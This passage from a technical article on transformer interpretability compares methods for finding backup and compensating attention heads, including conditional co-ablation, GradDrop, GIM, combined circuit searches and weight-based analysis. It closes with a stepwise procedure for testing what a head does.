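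However, a large loss from freezing heads doesn't show that they are backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by the best gradient estimate produced a loss of 1.36, although none of them was on the list. This may be because such a set contains suppressing heads like 10.7, which can't suppress less while they are frozen.

The researchers also tested whether the selected heads fill a gap in the circuit. They kept only a chosen circuit active, removed the name movers from it, and compared the resulting drop with the drop from the same removal in the full model. The difference between the two drops, called incompleteness, was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the eight selected heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. But heads chosen only by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at finding the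 listed backups. This suggests that a circuit with the wrong heads can fairly easily match the size of the full model's drop.

The method had a smaller advantage in the eight other models, where the researchers removed induction heads. Averaged over model families, the heads it chose did 6.7 times as much damage as random ones, compared with 6.9 times for the best gradient method and 4.2 times for single ablation. In three models, single ablation chose more damaging heads than the method did. The advantage over older methods is therefore clear only on the name task.

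### What conditional co-ablation misses

The researcher has to supply the primary heads, and the ranking is of little use if they are wrong. The previous section describes the problem of finding them.

The score subtracts squares, so the same increase in effect also scores higher for heads that already have a large effect. A head whose effect rises from 1.0 to 1.2 scores 0.44, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 scores only 0.08, although the second looks more like a backup. Gong and colleagues also tried dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them, which gave an AUC of 0.984 and put all eight listed backups in the top 20. They kept the subtraction because it has the exact link to interactions and because a ratio becomes unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

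A more basic limitation is that the score ranks heads highly when they start to matter more. A suppressing head that compensates by suppressing less ranks low, so the method could miss the 39% of self-repair on the name task that McDougall and colleagues attributed to two such heads.

The simpler readout in the last row of the table doesn't have this problem. It measures the change in each head's direct effect on the logit difference when the name movers are removed, so it counts both a backup that adds more and a suppressor that subtracts less. Its top eight heads repeatedly included head 10.7. Gong and colleagues treat this as an error, which is fair if the goal is to find backup heads but not if it is to find everything that compensates. The readout only works when the right and wrong answers are known. Its AUC of 0.971 is also partly due to how the list of backup heads was made, since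 Wang and colleagues characterised them by a similar measurement.

### Correcting gradients for cancellation

Gradient methods are much cheaper than ablating heads one at a time. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, which describes how sensitive the result is to a small change in that output:

estimated effect = (replacement output − normal output) · gradient

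Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the total effect of every component. The estimate can be badly wrong when later layers cancel most of a component's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.00 and a later layer cancels 0.90 of it, so the true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the cancellation by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the head looks irrelevant.

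Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced a correction called GradDrop in *AtP*. It repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which amounts to freezing the layer. In the example, the estimate is 1.00 when the layer that cancels is blocked, 0 when the head's own layer is blocked, and 0.01 when any of the other ten is blocked. GradDrop adds the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. This matches the true total exactly only by coincidence, but the head no longer looks irrelevant.

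GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, however many heads there are. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that the basic method had placed far too low. Two of these had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation, while the third had no direct effect. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

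GradDrop helps find primary heads whose effects later layers undo. It is much less useful for finding dormant backups, because it measures sensitivity in the intact model, where a dormant backup has none. GradDrop is the "best gradient estimate" that scored 0.665 in the table, and none of its top eight heads were listed backups.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to decide which components to patch first. Patching then exposes any false positives. To check for important components that the estimates missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the results with and without each one. But this check assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, and backups violate that assumption.

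*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a kind of self-repair that occurs inside a single head when attention is redistributed. If the head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information, lowering the attention score of either token leaves the head's output unchanged. An earlier head that helped this head find one of the tokens then seems not to matter.

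The gradient has the same blind spot. If sⱼ is the attention share of token j and gⱼ is how much the answer's logit would rise per unit of attention to it, then the gradient for that token's attention score is:

gradient for token j = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Tokens with the same information have the same g, so their terms vanish. With shares of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and g equal to 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first token is only 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, flattens the attention shares when computing the gradient. In this example the shares become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the same formula gives about 0.04. GIM also holds the normalisation scale fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

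On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on the main score, compared with 1.56 for the next best method that researchers could compare on every task. The two methods did about equally well on a second score, which ignores whether a component helps or harms. GIM's correction for attention may not be the main reason for the gain. In a separate test on finding the important words in a text, removing this correction often made little difference, while removing either of the other two usually hurt the results more.

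GIM still works from the intact model and does not search for later backup heads. It also assumes that all the interacting attention scores change together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail.

### Combining breaking and restoring

Breaking a component misses pairs in which either member is enough (OR), and restoring a component misses pairs in which both are needed (AND). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, run both kinds of search and compare the results. They look at the connections between components and sort them by which search finds them:

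| Found by breaking | Found by restoring | Type of connection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | additive |

This takes roughly twice the computation of an existing search, far less than testing combinations. To check the labels, the researchers removed one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small. Removing one OR connection changed the output little, as expected when another connection can make up for it. Removing two AND connections did about as much harm as removing one. On the name task, almost all the OR connections into a component came from heads with the same function.

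The sorting depends on how many connections each search returns. If the breaking search returns many more than the restoring search, some additive connections will appear only in the first list and be mistaken for AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore make the two lists about equally long, but this is a convention, and the true numbers may differ.

Removing the circuit found by the combined search hurt the model's performance on the task more than removing a circuit of the same size found only by breaking parts of the model, so the combined search had caught more of the alternative routes. The two circuits reproduced the model's normal behaviour about equally well, and a researcher who checked only that would not notice the missing routes.

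This method finds heads that already share the work. Neither search finds fully dormant backups, and both can miss partly active ones such as heads 10.2 and 11.2, whose interactions are close to zero.

### Looking for heads that behave alike

A backup head that does the same job as a primary head may be active on the same texts. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) uses this idea to propose groups of heads. For each text, Xu measures the largest share of attention that each head gives to any one token and records whether it is above or below that head's median. A statistical model then estimates which heads' states predict each other, and a clustering step groups the heads. Xu tests each group by ablation, zeroing its outputs and comparing the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size.

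In OLMo 1B, this method identified five heads in the first layer. Ablating them raised the model's loss on repeated sequences by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random groups of heads from that layer. The increase was slightly larger than when all 16 heads in the layer were ablated. However, the intact model gave the right token only 1% of the time on these sequences, so the result is weak evidence about heads that support a skill the model has.

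The ablation check is necessary because heads can be active together without jointly doing anything useful. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, Xu found a group of heads whose shared activity was well above chance, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions. Xu also used existing labels of what the heads do to choose among the clusters, so the proposed groups did not come from shared activity alone.

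Gong and colleagues tested a simpler version on the name task. They ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers. Without removing anything, this ranking reached an AUC of 0.93, close to that of conditional co-ablation. Much of that score was due to depth, because all eight listed backups are in the last three layers. When they ranked only the heads in those layers, the simpler version's AUC fell to 0.78, while that of conditional co-ablation stayed at 0.91.

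### Reading a head's function from its weights

A head's weights show what it would copy if it attended to a given token, whether or not it does so in the intact model. They can therefore reveal a backup before any ablation. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a general method called MAPS. It multiplies the model's embedding matrix, the head's output-value matrix and the model's final matrix to get a table of scores, with a row for each token the head might attend to and a column for each token it might promote. For a function such as naming a country's capital, MAPS calculates:

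score = share of example pairs (s, t) in which t is among the top tokens in the row for s

For name copying, s and t are the same name. A head counts as performing a function if its score is above 15%. The method needs example pairs for each function but doesn't run the model.

For name copying in Llama-3.1 8B, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often the heads promoted the name on test prompts. It was less reliable for other functions, such as giving the last letter of a word, where the correlation was 0.36 when the heads attended to the text normally.

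Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads that scored highest for a function. On a name-copying task, this reduced accuracy from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads left it at 100%. Choosing heads from the weights helps because the group can include backups as well as primary heads. But the groups could contain 150 heads or more, so the test doesn't show how much each head matters.

The weights that MAPS uses don't show where a head attends, so they can't distinguish a backup head from a primary head or from one that never attends to names in practice. Adding the attention pattern helps a lot. On the name task, Gong and colleagues found that attention from the last word to the correct name was enough on its own to reach an AUC of 0.96.

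The researchers also combined the two kinds of evidence by looking for heads that attended to the right name and whose weights copied names. Of these, they took the three with the largest direct effects as primaries and five with much smaller effects as likely backups. The primaries were the three name movers. Three of the likely backups were on the published list, and the other two were heads 11.1 and 11.6. When the researchers removed the name movers, the five heads' direct effects rose by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.05 for similar heads from the same layers. At least for copying names, researchers can therefore predict many of the backups without ablating anything. However, they need to know what the primary heads do, which is often what they are trying to find out.

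### A procedure for testing "head H does B"

No single method covers every kind of compensation, so the steps below combine several in a reasonable order. They require a set of prompts for behaviour B and a way to score that behaviour, preferably a logit difference.

1. **Compare the direct and total effects.** Measure what H adds to the answer by itself, then ablate it and let everything after it respond. If the total effect is much smaller, later parts are either compensating for H or normally cancelling what it writes. The comparison won't reveal compensation if H has almost no direct effect.

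2. **Avoid zero ablation.** Use a mean or resampled output, and average over many replacements if resampling. Zero can reverse a head's signal or exaggerate the change of scale. The choice also affects the search for backups. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, Gong and colleagues' AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.974, and that of single ablation rose from 0.603 to 0.753.

3. **Freeze later parts.** Ablate H again with later heads, MLPs and the normalisation frozen, then release them one group at a time to find out where the compensation comes from. Try more than one order, because one mechanism can take over when another is frozen.

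4. **Remove groups.** Choose likely partners from their weights, attention or shared activity, and remove them together with H. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more heads, so single scores can't predict it. Compare the result with several random groups from the same layers, since one random group can be misleading.

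5. **Rank the heads again after the removal.** Measure every remaining head with H and its known partners gone, and look for heads whose effect has grown as well as suppressors whose effect has shrunk. Add any that matter to the group and repeat. Test the final group on new prompts, because the search will have picked up some heads by chance.

6. **Report the intervention.** State which heads were removed and at which token positions, what replaced their output, which texts the replacement came from, what was frozen and how the answer was scored. Without these details, a reader could mistake a difference in method, like the one behind the 5% and 11% losses on the name task, for a disagreement about the model.
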